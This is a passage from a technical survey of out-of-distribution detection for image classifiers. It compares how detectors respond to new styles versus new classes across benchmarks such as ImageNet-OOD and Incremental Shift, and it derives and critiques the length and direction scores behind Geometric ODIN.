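The published class list doesn't quite match these rules, because it includes people, such as astronauts and nurses, and plants, such as blueberry and mango, though both are organisms. More importantly, the set has no new animals, so results on it don't show how well a detector would flag one, such as a fox.

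### Nine detectors on new styles and new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. The first three score columns show how well the detectors separate the new classes in ImageNet-OOD from known classes shown in damaged images (ImageNet-C), other renditions (ImageNet-R) or sketches. A detector that responded mainly to class would score well above 50% in these columns, because it would rate the known classes as more familiar. The last two columns show how well the detectors separate new classes in OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD from ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs.

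| Detector | What the score uses | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest probability | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Max-Logit | Highest logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | Log of the summed exponentials of the logits | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | Angle between features and class weights | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 85.8 | 80.7 |
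| ViM | Logits and unusual directions in the features | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | Logits after deleting many feature values | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | Logits after capping large feature values | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training features | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 76.0 | 64.8 |

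Every detector falls below 50% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. KNN scored the sketch of a known class lower than the photograph of a new class in almost three out of four pairs. Some ImageNet-C images may no longer show their class, so a low score for them can be justified. Low scores on ImageNet-R are harder to justify because people checked those images by eye.

An operator would notice this as false alarms, where the detector rejects images that the classifier labeled correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured what share of correctly classified images it also rejected. MSP rejected 18% of those from ImageNet-1K, 42% from ImageNet-R and 54% from ImageNet-C. The corresponding figures were 19%, 61% and 67% for Energy, and 22%, 69% and 85% for ViM.

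On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappears and ASH-B falls slightly behind MSP. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, by Max-Cosine, though the paper quotes Max-Logit's 0.7 as the best. The researchers looked at the images on which ViM and ASH-B disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to give low scores to images that looked like textures, and ASH-B to images with text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more such images, so part of their gains there probably came from style.

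Even Max-Logit's small gain is of doubtful use. In a more detailed breakdown, the AUROC for correctly classified ImageNet photographs against new classes was 86.9% with MSP and 86.3% with Max-Logit. For misclassified photographs it was 54.7% and 61.8%. If the classifier is right 76% of the time, the overall figures are

MSP: 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2%

Max-Logit: 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4%

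Max-Logit does better because it gives higher scores to photographs that the classifier gets wrong. This helps it find new classes but makes it less useful to an operator who wants to catch mistakes. When the researchers counted every misclassified image as OOD, MSP beat all eight other detectors in every comparison.

### Three checks for sensitivity to style

The restyled images might have been further from the training data than the new classes were. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using a separate network not trained on ImageNet. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, computed an AUROC for each group and fitted a line to each dataset. For Energy, the line for ImageNet-R started at an AUROC of 85% to 87%, and the line for ImageNet-OOD at 76% to 78%. The two lines also differed clearly for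 ViM and ReAct, but not for MSP. Distance, at least as measured by this network, therefore doesn't fully explain why the newer detectors respond more to style.

The researchers also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no images should count as familiar and the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred images as less familiar than ordinary photographs, and noisy images as more familiar. Blur and noise can evidently affect scores before a network has learned anything, though this doesn't show how much of the effect survives training. The ImageNet-OOD result also suggests that the dataset doesn't differ much from ImageNet-1K in sharpness or texture, since the untrained networks would probably have separated the two if it did.

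The last check uses a single photograph of an ostrich. A trained classifier recognized it with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. The researchers then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich, and MSP ranked the zoomed image above 95% of ImageNet-OOD, but Energy ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. One photograph proves little about others, but this one shows that an ordinary change of framing can greatly lower a correctly classified image's score.

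### Measuring both shifts by degree

ImageNet-OOD treats every class as either known or new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that there is no sharp boundary between the two. An "African bush elephant" has a different label from an "African elephant", and a picture labelled "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, which is a known class. Their Incremental Shift benchmark therefore grades each image by how far its content and its style are from ImageNet-1K.

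The grading relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a matching text get similar feature vectors. Long and colleagues multiply each vector by a matrix that rotates it without changing lengths or angles. They then treat the first half of the result as semantic and the second half as covariate. To learn a suitable rotation they need only text, because a caption is easy to edit. Take "a photo of a dog" as the starting caption, with "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a boat" as the two variants. Training reduces two quantities:

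semantic half: distance(photo of dog, sketch of dog) − distance(photo of dog, photo of boat) + margin

covariate half: distance(photo of dog, photo of boat) − distance(photo of dog, sketch of dog) + margin

Training thus places the two dogs close together in the semantic half and the two photographs close together in the covariate half. Since CLIP aligns text with images, the same rotation should work on images. Each test image then gets two distances to ImageNet-1K, one per half. To reduce noise, the researchers measure the distance to the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest. They divide each distance into eight levels, which sorts 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into a grid of 64 cells.

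The split works fairly well. CLIP classifies 70.1% of ImageNet-1K images correctly with the whole vector and 67.5% with the semantic half alone. On ImageNet-R, the semantic half does slightly better than the whole vector. The covariate half reaches only 7.3% on ImageNet-1K, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so it still contains some information about class.

In ImageNet-21K itself, style and class are harder to separate. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 88% are also at the highest semantic level, and none are at the lowest. Long and colleagues leave out cells with too few images. They made a second set with an image generator, combining ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, from realistic photographs to paper cut-outs. That set has 5,000 images in every cell.

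They summarize the results by fitting a line to each detector's AUROC across the eight levels, and they call the absolute value of the slope the detector's "sensitivity". The table restores the sign, so a positive number means detection gets easier as the shift grows. All values are in percentage points of AUROC per level, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | ImageNet-21K, semantic | ImageNet-21K, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
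|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |

(GradNorm uses the gradients of the network's parameters, DICE keeps only the most influential weights in the last layer, and RankFeat removes the dominant pattern from the features.)

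On ImageNet-21K, MSP gains 5.59 points per semantic level, or about 39 points from the lowest level to the highest. For most detectors, performance changes several times as much per semantic level as per covariate level. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on performance, except for RankFeat and GradNorm.

The negative covariate slopes are surprising, since new classes in DomainNet were easier to detect as sketches than as photographs. Long and colleagues suggest that the mild style changes in ImageNet-21K make it harder for the network to extract the content, while a drastic style, such as a paper cut-out, is conspicuous enough to lower the score by itself. The generated images only partly fit this explanation. Five of their eight slopes are positive, but the generator also leaves traces in every picture, and the researchers think these traces help the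 detectors.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky find that detectors respond more to covariate shift, while Long and colleagues find that semantic shift dominates. The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions and used different images.

| | ImageNet-OOD | Incremental Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Restyled known classes against new classes | ImageNet-21K or generated images against ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs |
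| Range of style | Damage, paintings, toys, sketches | Mostly narrow in ImageNet-21K, wide in the generated set |
| Boundary of a class | Hand-checked labels | CLIP distance, with no sharp boundary |
| Result | Share of pairs in the right order | Change in AUROC per level |

A detector that is equally sensitive to new content and new style can seem more sensitive to either one, depending on the test images. Suppose its familiarity score starts at 100 and falls by 5 for each unit of new content or new style. In a collection where content varies from 0 to 8 units and style only from 0 to 2, content can lower the score by 40 and style by 10, so semantic shift seems to dominate. But a sketch of a dog, with no new content and 10 units of new style, scores 50, while a photograph of a fried egg, with 6 units of new content and no new style, scores 70. The detector therefore rates the dog as less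 familiar, even though it belongs to the known class.

The semantic and covariate levels also have no common unit because they divide up two different distances, so slopes of 5.59 and 1.95 don't mean that class matters almost three times as much as style. Wider covariate levels would have given the same detector a steeper covariate slope.

Contamination may also explain part of the semantic slope. The lowest semantic levels include many images that effectively show known classes, and no detector should flag those images. Higher levels have fewer of them, and AUROC improves. Long and colleagues report an AUROC of 68.0% for MSP on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the part with larger semantic shifts, where label problems are rarer. The larger shifts themselves must also cause some of that difference, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

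The Incremental Shift results show that most of these detectors respond to how new the content is when style varies little. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the benchmark has no separate group of restyled images from known classes. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise this objection to an earlier grid of the same type and propose test sets in which known and new classes share the same styles. ImageNet-OOD does test for false alarms, and its results show that a drastic change of style can outweigh a new class, though not that style outweighs class for every pair of shifts.

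### Newer detectors on the same images

Both studies tested detectors published by 2023 on convolutional networks. Two later papers tested CLIP on ImageNet-OOD. CLIP needs no training on ImageNet-1K because it can measure how similar a picture is to each class name. MCM, the counterpart of MSP for CLIP, turns these similarities into probabilities and takes the highest as its score.

| Detector with CLIP | AUROC on ImageNet-OOD |
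|---|---|
| Energy | 76.8% |
| MCM | 78.3% |
| Max-Logit | 78.7% |
| LogitGap (2025) | 80.3% |
| CoOD (2026) | 84.6% |

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one. LogitGap beats MCM by two points, so the small gains of 2023 were not limited to convolutional networks.

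*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, which gains more than six points over MCM by checking an object's parts. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, and the detector checks whether the parts in a picture look right and are in the right places. A bucket, for example, has the same parts as a basket, but its body has a different texture. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, MCM wrongly accepts 81% of new-class images, while CoOD still accepts 51%. CoOD is also much slower, processing at most about 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

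The number of known classes makes an even bigger difference. With 100 ImageNet classes to recognize instead of 1,000, MCM's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rises from 78.3% to 90.3%. Classes such as fried eggs and capacitors are also new to CLIP only in the sense that their names are missing from the list of known classes, since CLIP's training data may include many images of them.

Whether a new style or a new class is easier to detect seems to depend on the detector, so the order of difficulty that Hsu and colleagues found may not be fixed. The LogitGap paper also adapted CLIP with one training image per class, using two existing methods, CoOp and ID-Like. CoOp detected new classes better than new styles, with 76.9% on ImageNet-OOD (new classes), 72.4% on ImageNet-R and 67.2% on ImageNet-Sketch (both new styles). ID-Like detected new styles better, with 68.6%, 75.5% and 75.3% on the same datasets.

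Liu and colleagues also tested detectors on known classes that look unusual. They counted pictures from the ObjectNet dataset as known, which show familiar objects against cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden or from extreme viewpoints. Most detectors did noticeably worse on these pictures, while CoOD remained competitive. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found that the best detector for one domain of known classes was not the best for another, so a detector that leads on ImageNet may not lead on pictures from a garden camera.

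## Deriving two scores from one classifier

The detectors compared so far give each image one score, so an operator who sees a low score can't tell whether the style or the class is unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues split one such score into two factors, a covariate score g and a concept score h, using quantities that an ordinary classifier already computes. The derivation needs only logarithms and a little geometry, but it doesn't establish whether g actually measures covariate shift and h concept shift.

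### From probabilities to a single score

A classifier with M classes and no idea what an image shows would give every class a probability of 1/M, the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's actual probabilities, P_i for class i, are from uniform:

KL = average over all classes i of ln((1/M) / P_i)

The KL divergence is zero if every P_i equals 1/M, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Tian and colleagues argue that predictions on shifted images should be less certain, and therefore closer to uniform.

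The next step replaces the probabilities with the logits, l_i. By the softmax formula, ln P_i is l_i minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. That logarithm is the same for every class, so the average becomes

KL = ln(sum of exp(l_j) over all classes j) − mean logit − ln M

The first term is known as the log-sum-exp, and it's always close to the largest logit. The sum includes the exponential of the largest logit, so it is at least that big. It has M terms, none of them bigger, so it is at most M times as big. Taking logarithms gives

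largest logit ≤ log-sum-exp ≤ largest logit + ln M

Now let U be the largest logit minus the mean logit. Subtracting the mean logit and ln M from all three parts leaves

U − ln M ≤ KL ≤ U

A large U therefore guarantees a prediction far from uniform, and a small U guarantees one close to it. But the two bounds are ln M apart, which is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000. If two images differ in U by less than that, the one with the larger U may have the smaller KL divergence.

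Other detectors also use scores close to U. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant T, which makes its top probability roughly (1 + U/T)/M. Apart from its adjustment of the pixels, ODIN should therefore rank images much as U does, a connection that Tian and colleagues point out. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces LogitGap, which in its basic form averages the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. This average equals U × M/(M − 1), and because the extra factor is the same for every image, basic LogitGap and U have identical AUROCs. The paper then drops the least likely classes, which U keeps in its mean, because their logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly add noise.

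### Splitting the score into length and direction

Let f be the feature vector of an image and w_i the weights of class i. The logit of class i is the product of three numbers:

l_i = ‖f‖ × ‖w_i‖ × cos φ_i

The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The angle between f and w_i is φ_i. Its cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

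Every logit contains the same ‖f‖, so it can be taken outside the brackets:

U = ‖f‖ × (largest ‖w_j‖ cos φ_j − mean of ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i) = g × h

The covariate score g is the length of the feature vector. The concept score h is the part in brackets, which compares how well the feature direction fits the predicted class with how well it fits the average class. Neither score can be negative.

The two scores distinguish the blurred dog from the fox in the first section's toy example, where MSP gave both images 63%. The sharp dog has g = 5 and h = 0.33. Blurring it lowers g to 2.5 and leaves h unchanged. The fox has the same g as the sharp dog but a lower h of 0.27.

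Many classifiers add a constant, or bias, to each logit. U then equals g × h plus the difference between the predicted class's bias and the average bias. The scores also have no absolute scale. If we doubled all the weights and halved all the features, every probability would stay the same, but g would halve and h would double. Values of g from different networks therefore can't be compared, and each network needs its own thresholds.

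### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, each with a weight vector of length 1. A familiar image has a feature vector of length 10, whose cosines with the three weight vectors are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean cosine is 0.3, so h = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and U = 10 × 0.6 = 6. The other rows change the feature vector's length, direction or both.

| Image | g | Cosines | Logits | h | U | Bounds on KL | KL | Top probability |
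|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 9, 1, −1 | 0.6 | 6 | 4.90 to 6 | 4.90 | above 99.9% |
| Half the length | 5 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 4.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.90 to 3 | 1.93 | 98% |
| New direction | 10 | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 5, 4, 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 to 2 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Both changes | 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 2.5, 2, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.10 to 1 | 0.43 | 59% |
| A third of the length | 3.33 | 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 3, 0.33, −0.33 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.90 to 2 | 1.00 | 90% |

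All five KL divergences lie within their bounds. For the familiar image, the three logarithms in the definition are −1.10, 6.90 and 8.90, which average 4.90. This is just above the lower bound because one class dominates, so the log-sum-exp is almost equal to the largest logit. With both changes, the lower bound is negative, so it adds no constraint beyond the fact that a KL divergence can't be below zero.

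U is 2 in both the third and the last row. In one, the feature vector changed direction, and in the other it shrank to a third of its length. An operator can't tell which happened from U alone, but can from g and h.

Other single scores don't solve this problem. In these two rows, the top probability is 73% for the new direction and 90% for the familiar image. But the familiar image's top probability would also be 73% if its feature vector shrank to a length of 1.88.

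A single score can also miss a change altogether. For example, an image with a feature vector of length 15 and cosines of 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1 has an h of only 0.4, a third lower than the familiar image's. But its U is 15 × 0.4 = 6, the same as the familiar image's, because the extra length offsets the poorer direction. A detector with two thresholds could flag this image for its low h.

### The case for reading length as style and direction as class

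Tian and colleagues give an intuitive reason for each score's name. The length of the feature vector depends only on the input, and they expect a network's activations to be weaker on images with an unfamiliar style, which would lower g. The concept score involves the predicted class, and they expect the choice of class to be less obvious for images with new content, which would lower h.

Tian and colleagues also draw on *Decoupled Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Liu and colleagues trained a network with only two features, so that every image became a point on a flat plot. Images of different classes lay at different angles from the origin, while images of the same class varied in their distance from it. Liu and colleagues concluded that the angle represents differences between classes and the length represents variation within a class, and noted that a single inner product mixes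 the two. Tian and colleagues identify covariate shift with variation within a class, and concept shift with differences between classes.

That last step is only approximate, because variation within the class "dog" includes breed, pose and how much of the picture the animal fills, and none of these is a change of style such as blurring or sketching. A low g could therefore come from an ordinary photograph of an unusual dog.

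For their own plot, Tian and colleagues trained a network with three features on CIFAR-10. They plotted ordinary test photographs alongside ones damaged by Gaussian noise. The noisy photographs clustered around the origin, so their feature vectors were very short, as the covariate score requires.

The plot is good evidence that severe noise can shorten feature vectors, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument. It shows only one kind of damage, in a network with three features instead of the usual hundreds. It includes no new classes, so it can't show whether the feature vector of a fox image would keep its length. A position near the origin also doesn't mean that the direction stayed the same, since short vectors can point anywhere. Noise may have made some of the photographs ambiguous, in which case h should fall too.

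Training gives a more general reason to expect long feature vectors for familiar images. Once the direction is right, extra length makes the prediction more confident. In the worked example, the familiar direction gives a top probability of 90% at length 3.33, 98% at length 5 and over 99.9% at length 10. Greater confidence in the right class lowers the usual training loss, so training favours long vectors for the training images. *Decoupled Networks* also separates length from angle for each filter inside a network, where length corresponds to the energy of a small patch of the image and angle to how well the patch matches the filter's pattern.

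The reading is exactly right in one special case. Suppose a network only multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero, without adding any constants. Halving every pixel value, which makes a photograph half as bright, would then halve every feature, so g would halve and h would stay the same. But real networks usually add constants in many layers, and most changes of style don't scale all the pixels equally. Blur, for example, removes fine detail but keeps large shapes, so it would probably weaken features that respond to fur more than those that respond to outlines, which would change the direction as well as the length.

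Face recognition research offers some support too. According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), several studies of faces found that the length of the feature vector reflected picture quality. But the paper also mentions that unknown samples often have shorter vectors than known ones, which suggests that length also responds to new content. It adds that unrecognizable images can strongly activate a network's filters, which suggests that a badly degraded picture could have a high g.

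### What the algebra leaves open

Tian and colleagues write the concept score as h(y, x), where y is the predicted class, not the true label. After training, both scores therefore depend only on the image, so neither can respond to a strict concept shift.

The algebra also doesn't show what either factor means. Any vector has a length and a direction, so U would factor in the same way for a network with random weights. It would also factor for the DomainNet classifiers trained to name a picture's style, but there the angle should separate styles instead of objects. What the angle represents must therefore depend on the training labels, which the derivation doesn't use.

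A fox could raise or lower g. If it activated few of the features learned from dogs, cats and horses, its feature vector would be short. If its muzzle activated the dog features and its ears the cat features, the vector could be long and point between the two classes. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) explains why new classes might shorten the vector. It defines length as the sum of the absolute feature values, which differs from g but measures much the same thing. Suppose an image has the features 3, 0 and 4, which sum to 7, and each class's weights are replaced by +1 or −1 according to their sign. A class with the signs +, −, + gets a logit of 3 − 0 + 4 = 7, which equals the length. A class with the signs +, +, − gets only 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. So when the active features match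 the positive weights of a class, the length equals the top logit of this simplified classifier. Park and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks under certain conditions. If length is a form of confidence, it should fall for anything that lowers confidence, including a new class.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of labels and used the length to detect images from other datasets, including CIFAR-100. Even after training with random labels, the length separated the training photographs from unfamiliar images, though this separation didn't hold for new CIFAR-10 photographs. When every training image had the same label, training didn't improve detection. Park and colleagues therefore call the feature norm "class-agnostic", meaning that it works whatever the training labels are. This is consistent with y not appearing in g, but it doesn't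 mean that g ignores new classes.

Other networks show the opposite effect. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the lengths of feature vectors across a range of ImageNet classifiers. Photographs from NINCO, a collection of new classes cleaned of known ones, tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet's own photographs. For such images, g would wrongly rate the new classes as more familiar than the known ones. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also reports that unfamiliar images can have long feature vectors that raise their scores, so it uses only the angle.

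Part of the reading may still be right. Müller and Hein also found that images of noise had fairly short vectors in most models, which agrees with the three-dimensional plot. A style score should fall for noise and stay about the same for new classes. Vector length roughly fits this pattern, except that it rose for new classes. Some of that rise could come from style, because NINCO's photographs may differ from ImageNet's in more than their classes.

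Müller and Hein found that feature lengths varied strongly both between and within the known classes in most of the networks they examined closely. A low g may therefore mean only that the image belongs to a class with short vectors. Comparing g with its usual value for the predicted class would help, provided the prediction is right.

Length and direction may not be independent. *PACE* (2026) examined embeddings, feature vectors that a model learns to compare items. It scaled every vector to the same length, projected the results into fewer dimensions and coloured each point by its original length. The lengths were mixed when training had used cosines, but when it had used plain inner products, long vectors gathered in one region and short ones in another, so direction largely predicted length. The classifiers considered here also use inner products, so a change in direction could come with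 a change in length. However, this evidence comes from contrastive embeddings, and classifiers may behave differently.

Tian and colleagues claim only a conceptual separation and think better scores can very likely be found. The safest approach is to treat g and h as a length and a direction until tests on a particular network show what changes them. Damaged photographs that people can still label should mainly lower g, and images of new classes in the same style as the training data should mainly lower h. The next section reports how far this held in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

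### An earlier split in Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues had already divided a classifier's confidence into two parts in *Generalized ODIN*. They started from the fact that an ordinary classifier assumes every image to be in-distribution. If d stands for that assumption, the rule for conditional probability gives

P(class | d, image) = P(class and d | image) / P(d | image)

The classifier's confidence is a class term divided by a domain term, and both may be low for an unfamiliar image. In Hsu and colleagues' example they are 0.09 and 0.10, so the classifier reports 90% confidence. It would report the same confidence for a familiar image with terms of 0.81 and 0.90. As with U, the combined number doesn't show which term is low, or in this case that both are.

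To recover the two parts, Hsu and colleagues changed the network so that each logit is the quotient h_i / g. An extra layer computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the features, and h_i measures how similar the features are to class i. This measure can be an inner product, a negative squared distance or a cosine. Both symbols have different meanings in Tian and colleagues' derivation.

Training can reduce the loss by raising h_i for the correct class or by lowering g, which enlarges all the logits. Typical images easily reach a high h_i, so there is less need to lower their g. For less typical images, h_i stays lower and g shrinks to compensate. Hsu and colleagues expect this to make h_i behave like the class term and g like the domain term. They acknowledge that the structure doesn't guarantee this split, and the network is trained without out-of-distribution images. *Hyperparameter-Free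 Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) uses a similar design, in which the network predicts a scale that multiplies the cosines.

Both versions of g are supposed to be low for unfamiliar images. A low g shrinks the logits in Tian and colleagues' product, which makes the prediction less confident, but enlarges them in the quotient, which makes it more confident. The domain term represents whether the image is in-distribution at all, not its style, so a blurred dog and a fox should both lower it.

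The cosine version, DeConf-C, scores an image by its largest cosine, so the length of the feature vector does not directly affect the score. On the DomainNet grid, it detected new styles better than new classes, the opposite of what we would expect if direction responded mainly to class. Its network was trained differently from an ordinary classifier, and a sketch may be a larger change than a new class, but a change of style evidently altered the direction of the features enough for a score based on angles to detect it.

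## Training a classifier so that both scores respond

Any ordinary classifier yields a g and an h, but its training does not reward shorter feature vectors for blurred or noisy images. Tian and colleagues therefore changed the last layer and retrained the network, a method they call Geometric ODIN. In their tests, g became much more responsive to damaged photographs, but also more responsive to new classes, which a pure style score should ignore.

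### Why feature lengths respond so little

The diagnosis comes from *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Tian, Hsu and colleagues. Training favours long feature vectors because they make correct predictions more confident. The other two factors of the logit have little room to grow, since a penalty on large weights keeps the class weights short and the cosine can't exceed 1. This happens for easy and hard photographs alike, and the researchers argue that the network ends up giving long vectors to shifted images as well.

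To check this, the researchers followed a network through its training on CIFAR-100 and tested it on clean photographs and on copies with Gaussian noise. The average lengths for the two sets stayed close throughout, while the average cosines diverged. Calibration worsened most when lengths grew and cosines hardly changed. That timing fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove that the lengths caused the miscalibration. The angles were already responding to the noise, so the result also gives little reason to change how the network handles them.

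Other papers avoid the same pressure in different ways. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* measures the norm in an earlier block of the network, where the loss affects it less directly. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) scale every feature vector to the same length during training, so the network can't lower its loss by lengthening them.

### The changed logit

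Geometric ODIN starts by splitting the original length and angle, marked with an asterisk, into two parts each:

‖f\*‖ = ‖f‖ + C_f

|φ\*| = |φ| − |C_φ|

The offsets C_f and C_φ are supposed to absorb whatever only lowers the training loss. The remaining ‖f‖ and φ should then reflect differences between images. For example, if a sharp image of a dog has a feature length of 10 and a blurred one has 9, an offset of 8 leaves lengths of 2 and 1, which increases the relative drop from 10% to 50%.

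Subtraction alone wouldn't make g a better detector, though. Taking 8 off every length leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Any improvement has to come from retraining the network with the offsets built in, which changes the features themselves. The new logit is

l_i = ((‖f‖ + β) / α) × ‖w_i‖ × cos φ_i

where β stands in for C_f and α for the cosine of C_φ. In the earlier paper, α and β were two numbers that the network learned once and applied to every image. Geometric ODIN computes them separately for each image, with a single linear layer for each. A sigmoid function keeps α between 0 and 1, and a softplus function keeps β above 0. The scores g and h use the new features and leave α and β out.

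With β = 3 and α = 0.5, a feature vector of length 2 has the same effect on the logits as one of length (2 + 3)/0.5 = 10 in an ordinary network. Halving the length to 1 reduces the effective length only to 8. The network can therefore be confident without producing long vectors, which weakens the training pressure that made all of them long.

However, nothing in the training forces the freed length to follow style, because the training set contains no shifted images. Letting β vary between images also weakens the original idea, in which β was the constant part of the length. The network could lower its confidence on a hard photograph by changing α or β without changing g.

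The formula rests on a small-angle approximation in which Tian and colleagues replace the exact expression for the original cosine, cos(φ_i − C_φ), with cos φ_i / cos C_φ. The two are equal when the original angle is zero, meaning the image points exactly along the class's weights. With a C_φ of 30°, the approximation gives 0.946 instead of 0.996 for a class at an original angle of 5°, and −0.58 instead of 0 for a class at a right angle to the image. An image can't point along the weights of every class at once, so the approximation can be good only for the class the image fits best, and a shifted image may not fit any class well. The training is still valid because the network learns with the new formula from the start, but the approximation error weakens the claim that the new ‖f‖ and φ are the responsive parts of the old ones.

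The earlier paper penalized values of α far from 1 because larger relaxation angles had made results worse. With CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, the cosine's AUROC rose from 82.3% in an ordinary network to 85.7% with the penalty, but fell to 72.6% without it. The length's AUROC rose from 79.4% to 94.5% with the penalty and to 84.8% without it. Geometric ODIN restricts α only to the range between 0 and 1.

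Straight after training, the network is overconfident, because α and β have learned to push the probability of the correct class towards 100%. Tian and colleagues then freeze the rest of the network and tune these two layers for 20 epochs on held-out photographs, with the logits as their input. The tuning multiplies all the logits of an image by the same positive number, so it changes the confidence but leaves the predicted class, g and h unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 0.1% on clean photographs and 7.1% on corrupted ones, compared with 1.5% and 14.8% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.0% and 8.4%, compared with 3.5% and 17.1%.

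### Results on whole datasets

For the detection tests, Tian and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers that are ten times wider than in the basic design. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives AUROCs in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "α-only" network leaves out β, which makes it a version of Generalized ODIN without that method's pixel adjustment.

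| Test set | Main difference | g | h | U | h, α-only network | MSP, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | style | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | class | 89.1 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.9 |
| SVHN | both | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.7 |

The scores g and h each do better on the type of shift they are named for. The covariate score leads by 3.0 points on corrupted photographs, and the concept score leads by 2.2 points on new classes. Their product, U, does best in all three rows, though on CIFAR-100 it beats the α-only network by only a few hundredths of a point.

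The differences between the two scores are small compared with what they share. If g measured only style and CIFAR-100 differed from CIFAR-10 only in class, g's AUROC on CIFAR-100 should be about 50%. It is 89.1%, well above its result on the corrupted photographs it was designed to detect. The comparison is imperfect because CIFAR-10-C includes mild damage that is hard to notice, and CIFAR-100 has more indoor objects than CIFAR-10, so the two datasets also differ in style. Even so, an operator who saw only a low g would have no good reason to suspect a lens problem before a new kind of animal.

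A further problem is that in the α-only column, h, a score based on direction, reaches 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, as good as the 76.8% of g, the score meant for style. Adding β lowered h there to 73.8%, so part of g's lead over h comes from making h worse.

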